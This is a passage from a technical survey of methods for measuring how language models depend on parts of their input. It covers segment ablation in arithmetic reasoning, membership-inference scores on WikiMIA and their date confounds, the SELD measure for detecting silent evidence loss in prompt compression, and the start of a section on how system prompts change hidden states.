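Dalton suspected that the models were recovering the carry from neighbouring text. A solution might state that the tens column gives 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1, and then that the hundreds column is 2 + 4 + 1. If we block only the second statement, the first still supplies the carry. Dalton therefore blocked the carry segment together with the one just before it. In the final version of the model, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, whereas it fell to 78.6% when Dalton blocked a random pair of segments.

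This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that losing the carry caused the errors. Blocking the pair also changed digits in other columns and made the model less likely to finish its solution normally. In the earliest version, accuracy fell to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% when random pairs were blocked, but the difference in how often the relevant digit changed was within the margin of error.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 if it can read at least one of two segments, and 0.50 if it can read neither. Blocking either one alone has no effect, so testing one span at a time would give both segments a score of zero, even though blocking both lowers the probability by 0.45. Xu and colleagues found this problem with duplicated text, but redundant segments need not look alike.

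Conversely, if the model needs both segments, blocking either one lowers the probability by 0.45, and so does blocking both. Adding the separate effects would then count the same loss twice.

Testing combinations would reveal both patterns, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and 144 sentences form 10,296 pairs. A practical alternative is to choose groups by meaning, as Dalton did. *KisMATH* (2025) blocked the steps along a path of reasoning to the answer in school mathematics problems, and found that the models became significantly less certain of the answer. Larger groups also need controls of the same size. In Dalton's final model, blocking a random pair of segments lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, more than a third of the loss from blocking the carry and the segment before it.

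## Comparing answers with and without a retrieved document

A model may have learned a retrieved document's contents in training. It could then answer from either source, so deleting the document may not change the answer even if the model had used it. A second copy in the prompt can hide the model's dependence in the same way.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran models with and without a supplied document. They tested whether adding the document changed the final token's hidden state differently when the model had seen that document in training.

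### Reading and remembering can produce the same text

Suppose a document states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a model given this document answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital. The model would probably have given the same answer without the document. If the document had named Sydney instead, the answer "Sydney" would be good evidence that the model used the document. When the document agrees with the model's memory, the answer is the same whichever source the model used.

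In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured context use partly by the cosine similarity between an output token's last-layer hidden state and the average vector of the context tokens it attended to most. High similarity doesn't show that the model used the document, because an answer recalled from memory could resemble a matching document just as closely.

Yu and colleagues used exposure to a document in training as a proxy for whether the model answered from memory or from the retrieved document. A model can answer from memory only if it has learned the content, so a consistent difference between seen and unseen documents might reflect a difference in source. But a model can also answer from the retrieved copy of a document that it saw in training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their score detects exposure but does not establish which source produced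 an individual answer.

### A difference with a sign

They put a 128-token passage into a prompt that asked the model to continue a text, then ran the same prompt with the passage left out. Both prompts ended in "Answer:", so the final token was the same. Their score at layer l is

score_l = (h_l − h'_l) · v_l

As before, h_l and h'_l are the final token's states with and without the span, which here is the passage. The vector v_l has length 1 and points in the direction along which the differences h_l − h'_l varied most across 100 passages (their first principal component).

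Suppose the state without the passage is (10, 0, 0) and v is (0, 1, 0). The table shows the cosine and the score for four possible states with the passage.

| State with the passage | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 0) | 0.98 | 2 |
| (10, −2, 0) | 0.98 | −2 |
| (10, 0, 2) | 0.98 | 0 |
| (10, 4, 0) | 0.93 | 4 |

The first three states have the same cosine but different scores, because the score measures which way the state moved along v and how far. Movement perpendicular to v doesn't affect the score, as in the third row. The sign is meaningful only for comparing passages measured with the same v, since −v describes the same axis equally well.

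A chosen direction can sometimes be translated into words by finding the vocabulary items closest to it. At layer 40 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the items closest to v included "Unfortunately", "regret" and "sorry". Yu and colleagues interpret these words as a signal of uncertainty about the source. A simpler explanation is that, in the run without the passage, the model was about to apologise for not having it.

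### Results for nine models

The nine models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Yu and colleagues used 250 Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA benchmark, half labelled as seen in training and half as unseen. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the scores at 10 to 23 layers. They trained it on four fifths of the passages and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The classifier also received some measures of how the output changed, but leaving these out made almost no difference on average.

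Yu and colleagues report AUC (the AUROC of earlier sections), which here is the chance that a random seen passage ranks above a random unseen one. Their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95. Three likelihood baselines, which measure how predictable the model finds a passage, reached at most 0.55 to 0.60. The table also includes two other classifiers they trained. One used only the last-layer state from a single run on the passage, and the other used the straight-line distance between the two runs' states at each layer.

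| Model | Best likelihood baseline | Single run | Distance between runs | Yu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.565 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.575 | 0.812 | 0.734 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.575 | 0.732 | 0.929 | 0.869 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.596 | 0.718 | 0.692 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.732 | 0.821 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.579 | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.869 |
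| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.562 | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.567 | 0.775 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.550 | 0.743 | 0.855 | 0.923 |
| Mean | 0.572 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.836 |

The second run accounts for only part of the score's average lead of 0.26 over the likelihood baselines. The score is fed to a classifier trained on labelled examples, while each baseline gives one number per passage. A classifier trained on a single run already closes 0.19 of the gap, and it beats the two-run score in both Llama models. Keeping the sign and direction adds only about 0.02 over plain distance, and plain distance did better in four of the nine models.

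The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.778 in the paper's main table but 0.957 in later tables, apparently on the same task and passages. The number of layers doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the main table lists 12 layers for this model and one of the later tables lists 11.

### Where in the network the difference appears

Yu and colleagues also tested layers one at a time and found a different pattern in each model family. Mistral-7B scored highest in the middle of the network, at layer 18 (0.892). Llama-3.1-8B scored highest late, at layer 28 (0.753), with the signal scattered over many layers. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at layer 10 (0.902), and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had two peaks of 0.843, at layers 6 and 21. The 14B model's score fell to 0.258 at layer 27, well below chance, which they take as a sign of active suppression.

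These tests used only 50 passages. With 25 in each group, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.08, and picking the best and worst of 28 to 48 layers exaggerates the extremes. The peaks are probably too high to be chance, but the layers where they occur are doubtful. In a comparison that appears to use all 250 passages, the best single layer reached only 0.670 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.783 in Mistral-7B. The suppression is also doubtful, because all four models had some layer at 0.32 or below, and classifiers tested on small samples can fall below chance for statistical reasons alone.

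### Patching one state and adding noise to many

To test whether the peak layers mattered, Yu and colleagues used activation patching. In the run with the passage, they replaced the final token's state with its state from the run without the passage. The AUC changed by less than 0.01. They suggest that later layers recovered the lost information, because the patch affected only one token.

This is plausible, since the passage's own tokens keep their states and the next layer can attend to them again. (Yu and colleagues credit residual connections, but on their own these would only carry the replaced state forward.)

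However, the test doesn't show that recovery happened. The classifier uses scores from many layers. A patch at layer 18 sets that layer's score to zero for every passage, but it can't affect layers 1 to 17. In a separate test, leaving any one layer's score out of the classifier lowered the AUC by at most 0.006. We should therefore expect the patch to have little effect even if later layers recovered nothing. Comparing the final token's states after the patched layer would show whether recovery happened.

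Yu and colleagues then added random noise to every token's state across a block of neighbouring layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise at layer 28 alone had lowered the AUC by 0.001, but noise across layers 25 to 31 lowered it by 0.021. In Mistral-7B, noise across layers 14 to 22 lowered it by 0.045. They conclude that the information is spread over several layers, so the model can make up for damage to one of them.

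The evidence for this is weak. The falls of 0.021 and 0.045 are not much larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 variation between test folds, and Yu and colleagues report no control block of the same size at a similar depth. Noise in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered the AUC by about 0.4, but noise in the first eight or so layers had a similar effect in all three models tested, probably because early noise harms everything the model computes afterwards. None of these tests measured whether the model's answer changed, so they are not evidence about reliance.

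### The seen passages are also the older ones

A more basic problem is the choice of passages. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen passages come from pages created before 2017 and the unseen ones from pages created after 1 January 2023. The unseen passages listed in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) include ones on the 2023 Tokyo Marathon and the March 2023 Academy Awards.

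A classifier can therefore separate the two groups by date without any information about a model's training. *SoK* (2024), a review of such benchmarks, reports that a classifier based only on word counts reached an AUC of 0.994 on WikiMIA's 128-token passages, higher than any of the nine results above. The most useful words were mostly years, such as 2014 and 2023.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used an even simpler rule, labelling a passage as seen if the latest date in it was before 2023. The rule found 52.3% of the seen passages while mislabelling 5% of the unseen ones. The best published method with access to a model had found 43.2% at the same error rate.

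Dates could easily affect Yu and colleagues' score. A passage about 2023 should move the final token's state differently from a passage about 2014, even if the model had seen both passages or neither. Subtracting the state from the run without the passage doesn't remove this effect, because only the other run includes the passage and its dates.

Their main control was for topic. They paired each seen passage with the most similar unseen one, which raised the average similarity within pairs from 0.32 to 0.51. The score's AUC changed by at most 0.058 in the three models tested, while the AUC of plain distance fell from 0.929 to 0.580 in Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that the score, unlike plain distance, doesn't depend mainly on topic. But pairing by topic may not control for date, since articles about the 2015 and 2023 editions of a marathon have the same topic.

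The other controls don't rule out dates as the explanation either. Shuffling the labels brought the AUC down to 0.5, but it would do the same to a signal based on dates. The score also worked when the models summarised the passages or answered questions about them, but if these were the same passages, they had the same date gap. Training a word-count classifier on the same 250 passages would have been a more useful check.

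Yu and colleagues also tested three models on BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. They describe the unseen excerpts as coming from books outside a known training collection, but Shi and colleagues say these books were all first published in 2023, so this benchmark has a date gap too. In *SoK*, word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.937 on this benchmark.

BookMIA also has many excerpts from each book, so a classifier may learn to recognise books or authors. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, their word-based classifier's score fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Yu and colleagues don't mention separating authors in this way.

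It is also unclear whether the unseen passages were absent from the models' training data. Fu, Wang and colleagues point out in *MIA-Tuner* that WikiMIA is valid only for models trained or released before January 2023, and all the models here came out in 2024. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) gives December 2023 as the end of the training data for Llama 3.3, a close relative of Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 may well have been trained on articles about events in early 2023.

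The likelihood baselines' low scores fit this explanation. The same three methods averaged 0.65 to 0.72 on the older models that Shi and colleagues tested, compared with 0.60 at most here. If the newer models had seen many of the supposedly unseen passages, these methods would have less of a difference to detect, while a classifier that relied on dates would work as well as before.

### The collapse on MIMIR

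The score failed on one benchmark, the Wikipedia part of MIMIR, where its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for the three models tested. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the seen and unseen documents, saying that the seen ones come from the Pile and the unseen ones from Wikipedia and patents. But elsewhere in the paper they say that both groups are Wikipedia articles.

The second description matches the benchmark's source. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, drew the seen and unseen documents from the Pile's training and test sets, one source at a time. A mismatch between the two sets would also be an odd reason for failure, since different kinds of text are usually easier for a classifier to separate.

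One likely explanation is that MIMIR has no systematic date gap, so a signal based on dates disappears. Duan and colleagues found that existing detection methods were also close to chance on most of the benchmark, and attributed the earlier successes to date differences.

Another explanation is that MIMIR's labels don't apply to these models. Duan and colleagues designed MIMIR for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia. Llama, Mistral and Qwen were trained on other datasets, which probably included the Wikipedia articles held out of the Pile. In that case, the models had seen the articles labeled as unseen as well as those labeled as seen, so there was no difference in exposure to detect. The result can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the claim that the score detects exposure.

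A better test would use a model whose training order is public. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of such a model saved partway through training, and compared text sampled from before that point with text from later in the same shuffled sequence, so the two groups differ only by chance. Word-based classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on its Pythia data, and none of six published detection methods did significantly better than chance. The necessary data isn't public for Llama or Qwen, but Yu and colleagues' score could be tested this way on the open model families Pythia or OLMo.

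### Passages used twice

Yu and colleagues chose v using 100 passages, then included those passages among the 250 they evaluated. The overlap probably has little effect on the main results, because finding the direction of greatest variation doesn't use the labels.

It matters more for a second version of the score, in which v points from the average difference for unseen passages to the average for seen ones. This version raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.969 in Mistral-7B, and by about 0.025 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The labels of the 100 passages helped determine this v, so their scores partly reflect their own labels.

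An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the differences between runs are pure noise in 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and v is computed from 50 seen and 50 unseen passages. Each passage shifts its own group's average towards itself, so the 50 seen passages score about +6.4 and the 50 unseen ones about −6.4. The other 150 passages score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

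If we pick a seen and an unseen passage at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them helped to choose v, and the ranking is then almost always right. In the other 36% of cases, the ranking is right half the time. The AUC is therefore about 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, even though there is nothing to detect.

Real hidden states vary along far fewer independent directions, so the inflation should be smaller. Most of the gain in Mistral-7B may be genuine, because its fifth principal component, which Yu and colleagues also found without labels, reached 0.963. Their label-shuffling test can't measure the inflation, because it doesn't change the scores. The simplest remedy is to choose v again for each test, using only the training passages.

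### Forcing the model to read or to remember

Even a valid test of exposure would not show which source the model used. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to control the source directly. They first tested whether a model could supply a name without the passage that contained it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it; otherwise they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

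A classifier using hidden states from a single run distinguished the two cases with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. (Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the two classes, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers that used only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the result. However, the prompt contained the name in only one case, so the classifier may be detecting whether the answer was available to read. Its training examples also don't include the harder case in which both sources were available.

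*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a model gives the same answer with or without a relevant document. For example, a model answers "Paris" whether it is given a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France or an irrelevant sentence. When asked afterwards where the answer came from, it names the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. Replacing the document's stored keys and values after the model had answered never changed this report in any of the four models tested.

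Afendulev and colleagues then copied the stored keys and values of all the question and answer tokens from one run into the other, but left the document unchanged. In every case, the model's report switched to match the run they had copied from. Patching the final token's state had almost no effect in Yu and colleagues' study, but that patch left the states of all the other tokens in place. The copied vectors may, however, have encoded only that a relevant document was present. Afendulev and colleagues say their main comparison can't distinguish this from the model having used the document.

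## Deleting evidence while the answer stays the same

Leaving a document out of a prompt removes its content but also shortens the prompt. To separate these effects, *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) deletes either a sentence that supports the answer or one of exactly the same length that doesn't, and tests which deletion affects the model more.

Lei and Liu studied context compression, which shortens long prompts to save computation. A common check is to ask the model the same question before and after compression, and accept the shortened text if the answer stays the same. In their example, a US travel guide includes an instruction to drive on the right, and compression removes it. One model still answers "the right" when asked which side of the road cars drive on, because that is its default. Another model given the same shortened guide answers "the left", because its default is different. Lei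 and Liu call the first case silent evidence loss, meaning that compression removed evidence for the answer without changing the answer.

### An equally long control

Prompt length can affect a model even when the extra text is irrelevant. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between a problem's facts and the question about them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the original problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when they stopped models from attending to the inserted text, which left distance as the only difference from the short prompt. Deleting one sentence shifts the later text by far fewer positions, but that shift could still cause part of the change in hidden states.

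Lei and Liu matched each supporting sentence with a non-supporting one from the same paragraph that had exactly as many tokens. Suppose both sentences have 20 tokens. Deleting either one moves the text before both of them 20 tokens closer to the final token and leaves the text after both at the same distance. The text between them moves closer only if we delete the later sentence, but this stretch is short because both sentences are in the same paragraph. Both deletions still shift positions relative to the original prompt, but the shift is nearly the same, so it shouldn't favour either.

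Looser controls are more common. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral filler that matches their word count but may not match their token count. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deleted a key passage in 64 cases, and the share of exactly correct answers fell by 77.6 percentage points. There was no such drop in the 59 cases where they could delete another passage of similar length instead. The key passage's content therefore mattered, but the size of the effect isn't representative, because they had chosen cases where earlier answers were right only with the passage. Lei and Liu's test is harder because it has to detect lost evidence when the answer stays the same.

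### The test

Lei and Liu drew 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets of questions that require several facts to answer, with the supporting sentences labeled. They tested four main models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B. The two Qwen models split text into tokens the same way, but Mistral and Olmo each split it differently, so Lei and Liu matched deletion lengths using each model's own tokens. They found exact matches for 985 to 1,186 questions per model. This gave 4,459 pairs of deletions across the four models, because a few questions supplied more than one pair.

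A measure of change passes a pair if its score is higher when the evidence is deleted than when the control sentence is deleted. A tie counts as half a pass. The pass rate is the share of pairs passed, averaged over questions. A measure that depended only on the amount of deleted text would tie on every pair and have a pass rate of 50%, the same as guessing.

The pass rate doesn't require a baseline for unrelated prompts, because subtracting the same number from both scores wouldn't change which is higher. This avoids one of the main difficulties with raw cosines. However, correcting the vectors themselves, for example by mean-centring, could still change that order.

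### Measuring the hidden state and the output

The study applies the cosine distance used in the earlier cases to the final token's last-layer state, after the model's final normalisation. Its other measures use the model's output.

Lei and Liu's own score, SELD, compares the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at the first position of the answer. It first centres each list of log-probabilities by subtracting the list's average. If z and z' are the centred lists for the original and shortened prompts, the score is

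SELD = 1 − cos(z, z')

This centring subtracts the same number from every entry in a list, whereas mean-centring in the truncation experiment subtracted a vector averaged over many texts. Without the centring used here, the large negative values that all log-probabilities share would dominate the cosine. The score also stays the same if the model becomes uniformly more or less confident, because that multiplies the centred list by a constant.

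Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric relative of KL divergence. It averages the KL divergences of two distributions P and Q from their midpoint M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, and tokens with tiny probabilities contribute almost nothing to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, used it to find the sentence an answer depends on most. They deleted each sentence in turn and added up the divergence over the whole answer, but did not match the sentences for length. Lei and Liu measured the divergence only at the answer's first token, so their results may not carry over to a sum over the whole answer.

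The drop in answer likelihood measures how much less probable the original answer becomes after a deletion. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used a similar quantity to evaluate its method, which deletes many random sets of sentences and fits a weight for each sentence to predict the effect. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) presents a method for detecting unsupported answers. It compares the model's next-token predictions when the prompt contains the retrieved documents with its predictions when the prompt contains random ones. The distance between the predictions accounts for how similar the tokens' embeddings are, so a shift between two near-synonyms adds little to it. Lei and Liu adapted this distance to compare the 100 most likely tokens before and after a deletion.

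The table gives the pass rates for the 3,057 pairs in which the model's answer stayed the same after both deletions.

| Measure | Pass rate | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% | Main tests against JS divergence and answer likelihood, fixed in advance |
| Cosine distance between final hidden states | 82.5% | Post hoc |
| JS divergence | 70.3% | Comparison fixed in advance |
| LUMINA, adapted | 66.7% | Post hoc |
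| Drop in answer likelihood | 53.9% | Comparison fixed in advance |
| Answer agreement | 50% | At chance by definition |

SELD beat JS divergence by 12.4 points and answer likelihood by 28.8, with margins of error of about 2 and 3 points, and it beat both in each of the four models. Lei and Liu fixed these comparisons before running any model on the questions, though they did not register them externally. They added the hidden-state result for these questions afterwards. But in an earlier test on other 2WikiMultihopQA questions, they had decided before reading the outputs to compare the hidden-state cosine with JS divergence. The cosine beat JS divergence by 9.4 to 12.5 points in the three models tested.

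Looking only at unchanged answers disadvantages answer likelihood, because it leaves out the cases where the original answer lost most of its probability. Lei and Liu acknowledge this and treat the comparison with JS divergence as more important. Across all pairs, SELD still led JS divergence by 10.3 points and answer likelihood by 21.7.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) also found that answer likelihood is a weak guide to where an answer came from. The paper tested whether likelihood could separate claims drawn from a supplied text from claims the model remembered. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 in the one model where the paper reports it. Here again, a second copy of the fact or the model's own memory can keep the answer likely after a passage is deleted.

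In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) introduced PECoRe, which compares a translation model's predictions with and without the preceding sentences. They tested which measures best identified the words that human annotators had marked as depending on context. KL divergence, which uses the whole distribution over possible next words, did as well as or better than measures based only on the predicted word's probability.

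### How the output measures can miss the change

A model with four possible answers shows how SELD and JS divergence can disagree. Suppose deleting the evidence leaves the score of the top answer alone but swaps the scores of two unlikely ones, while deleting the control sentence halves every score. (These scores are logits, and their centred values equal the centred log-probabilities.)

| Prompt | "right" | "left" | "both" | "neither" | SELD | JS divergence | Drop in log-likelihood |
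|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Evidence deleted | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Control deleted | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The model answers "right" every time. Deleting the evidence produces little JS divergence, because "left" and "both" have tiny probabilities before and after the swap. Deleting the control lowers the probability of "right" from 99.97% to 97.7%, so JS divergence and answer likelihood both wrongly rank the control above the evidence. SELD ranks them correctly, because deleting the control halves every score, which leaves the direction of the centred list unchanged.

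Lei and Liu give a similar real case, chosen as an illustration. Olmo-3-7B had to say whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The evidence deletion removed the sentence giving Lang's birthplace, and the control deletion removed one about an expedition he led. The model answered "No" to the full prompt and after each deletion. SELD was higher for the evidence deletion (0.0034 versus 0.0009), but JS divergence was higher for the control (0.001 versus 0.0000002). Among pairs with unchanged answers, there were 535 in which only SELD scored the evidence deletion higher than the control, but in another 528 SELD did not score it higher.

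JS divergence does better if we first flatten both distributions by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. Lei and Liu proved that at very high temperatures it becomes proportional to the squared distance between the centred lists:

‖z − z'‖² = (‖z‖ − ‖z'‖)² + 2 ‖z‖ ‖z'‖ × SELD

The first term on the right measures a change in overall confidence, and the second measures a change in the pattern of scores. In the example, the squared distance is 32 for the evidence, all from the pattern term, and 24 for the control, all from the confidence term. JS divergence would therefore rank this pair correctly at a high enough temperature. In Lei and Liu's earlier development data, raising the temperature from 1 to 16 improved JS divergence's pass rate by 4.1 to 20.6 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but made it worse at detecting that an answer had changed in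 four of them.

### Why the hidden state gives almost the same result

The output matrix W maps the final normalised state h linearly to logits, z = Wh, so SELD and the hidden-state cosine both compare the same underlying states. Their pass rates differed by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Lei and Liu don't claim that either is better or that they are equivalent.

A linear relation doesn't guarantee equal cosines, because a matrix can stretch some directions more than others, as the normalisation gains did in an earlier example. SELD effectively gives more weight to hidden-state directions that change many logits at once, while the hidden-state cosine weights all coordinates equally. The close agreement between the two measures is therefore partly an empirical finding about these models. It also applies only to the final layer, since Lei and Liu did not test whether the cosine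 at earlier layers would detect the missing evidence.

The same linear relation helps explain why SELD doesn't need the likely tokens. Lei and Liu recalculated SELD using only part of the vocabulary, again in an unplanned analysis of cases where the answer stayed the same.

| Tokens used | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 likeliest | 73.2% |
| 100 likeliest | 78.6% |
| 1,000 likeliest | 81.0% |
| All | 82.3% |
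| All except the 100 likeliest | 82.3% |
| All except the 1,000 likeliest | 82.4% |

(The figure for all tokens is slightly below 82.7% because this analysis gives equal weight to each combination of model and dataset.)

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the logits are highly redundant. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that about as many log-probabilities as the state has coordinates are normally enough to recover the state, up to a linear transformation. Their example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and a hidden state with an estimated 4,600 coordinates. Removing 1,000 of those tokens would leave far more log-probabilities than are needed to recover the state.

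Lei and Liu conclude that deleting evidence leaves a trace in the answers the model doesn't give. Their result is just as consistent with a general change in the final state as with a change in the model's preferences among alternative answers. Most tokens outside the top 1,000 are probably not plausible answers to the question, but their logits still change whenever the final state does.

The method of comparison also matters. The cosine still did better with only the 10 most likely tokens than JS divergence did with the whole vocabulary. JS divergence scored 68.9% when averaged in the same way.

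### When the answer itself is lost

SELD and the hidden-state cosine are worse at detecting when compression destroys a correct answer. Lei and Liu tested this with two models on outputs from several compressors. They counted an answer as lost if its word-overlap score fell from at least half the maximum to zero. Answer agreement detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.978, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for JS divergence and answer likelihood, 0.72 to 0.79 for SELD, and 0.71 to 0.79 for the hidden-state cosine.

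Answer agreement has an obvious advantage here, because an answer has to change to go from partly right to completely wrong. Its errors come from answers that change but remain at least partly right. SELD gives the winning token no more weight than any other in the vocabulary, so a tiny movement of the final state can change the answer while hardly affecting the angle, as in the earlier worked calculation.

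The two checks are therefore more useful together. In the development data, Lei and Liu looked for prompts where the answer had changed, or had stayed the same even though a supporting sentence was missing. Averaging the rankings from SELD and answer agreement gave an AUROC 2.8 points higher than SELD alone and 16.2 points higher than answer agreement alone.

### Other differences between the two sentences

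Although the two sentences are the same length, the supporting one is usually more closely related to the question, so deleting it might change the state more even if the model doesn't need it for the answer. Lei and Liu partly controlled for this by limiting how much more the supporting sentence could overlap with the question's wording than the other sentence did.

They also tested six scores that used only the question and the deleted sentence, without running any of the four models. Simple word overlap passed 64.2% of the pairs with unchanged answers. The best of the six used a separate model trained to rank texts by relevance, and it passed 75.7%. That is higher than JS divergence's rate and 7 points below SELD's, and for the smallest Qwen model the gap to SELD was within the margin of error. Much of SELD's success could therefore come from the sentence's relevance to the question, although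 relevance as measured here doesn't explain all of it.

A second experiment reduces this concern somewhat. Lei and Liu took real outputs from LLMLingua-2, a compressor that drops individual words, at half the original length. They removed the surviving supporting words from one version and an equal number of non-supporting words from the other. They then refilled both with words the compressor had dropped, so that the two prompts had the same number of tokens. SELD passed 83.2% of these pairs and JS divergence passed 74.4%. SELD also led on a fifth model, Granite-3.3-8B. When the removed non-supporting words overlapped with the question at least as much as the supporting ones, SELD still passed 67% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model.

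At this compression rate, only 3,702 of the 9,656 question-model combinations could be matched exactly. The questions that could be matched had fewer supporting sentences or shorter texts than the rest, so these pass rates may not apply to compressed prompts in general.

### Scores from different questions

The pass rate compares two deletions from the same text, but a deployed system would often have only one compressed prompt and need to decide whether its score is too high. Lei and Liu tested this case without matched controls, comparing LLMLingua-2's compressed prompts with each other within each combination of model, dataset and compression rate. The prompts they compared had left the answer unchanged and kept similar amounts of text overall. The prompt that had kept less of its supporting text got the higher score in only 44% to 56% of comparisons, whether they used SELD, JS divergence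 or LUMINA.

Lei and Liu attribute this to differences in how much change each prompt tolerates. A SELD score of 0.003 might be high for one question and ordinary for another, so these results don't give a threshold that works across questions. To correct for this, they divided each score by the score for deleting an irrelevant sentence from the same text, but this lowered the AUROC of both SELD and the hidden-state cosine for detecting lost answers by 4 to 9 points.

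SELD did better across questions when the difference in evidence was extreme. Provence, a compressor that keeps or drops whole sentences, produced enough outputs for six comparisons between those with at least 90% of the supporting text and those with at most 10%. SELD's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 and was higher than that of JS divergence in all six.

### Supporting sentences and necessary ones

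Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that causes a model to make a statement from text that only supports the statement. The labels in Lei and Liu's main test identify a sentence that supports the answer, but the model might have used another sentence or answered from what it learned in training.

Documents also often contain the kind of redundancy that hid dependence in earlier cases. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) covers parts of document pages and checks whether a model's answer changes. For 41% to 56% of the questions about repeated facts, covering the labelled copy had no effect but covering every copy changed the answer. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, similarly found that removing two different pieces of evidence together did far more harm than removing either one. SELD might still register the loss of one piece of evidence, but a high score wouldn't show that the remaining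 text was insufficient.

To test whether the models were answering from training, Lei and Liu looked at 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same even though the deleted sentence contained the only mention of the answer or of an entity needed to reach it. Without any text to read, the models answered only 87 correctly, so correct recall explains few of the unchanged answers. But this check doesn't count cases where a model would have given the same wrong answer without reading anything.

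The best evidence on necessity comes from MuSiQue, a dataset that pairs each answerable text with a version labelled unanswerable. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Lei and Liu compared the unanswerable version with an equally long one that kept the key paragraphs. The unanswerable version scored higher on SELD for 83.2% of questions and on the hidden-state cosine for 83.0%. This supports the idea that the final state changes more when the text no longer contains enough evidence to answer.

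The models repeated a correct answer for 18% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly from the full text, even though the new text was supposedly insufficient. A strong result would be most useful for these answers, but SELD's pass rate fell to 67.2%, compared with 58.1% for JS divergence. This group included only 141 different questions, and the difference between the two measures was within the margin of error.

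## Adding, removing and varying a system prompt

A system prompt supplies instructions, whereas the spans in the earlier cases mostly supplied facts or text to continue. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes it as the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. They apply to the whole conversation and might tell the model to answer in bullet points, play a character or refuse certain requests.

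Relying on an instruction means following it, but many instructions matter only for some questions. A model told never to give legal advice should explain photosynthesis as it would without the instruction. If its hidden states barely change on that question, we learn nothing about whether the instruction works.

### Comparing arrangements of states

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 100 general questions, with each of 20 system prompts and without one, and compared the runs using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

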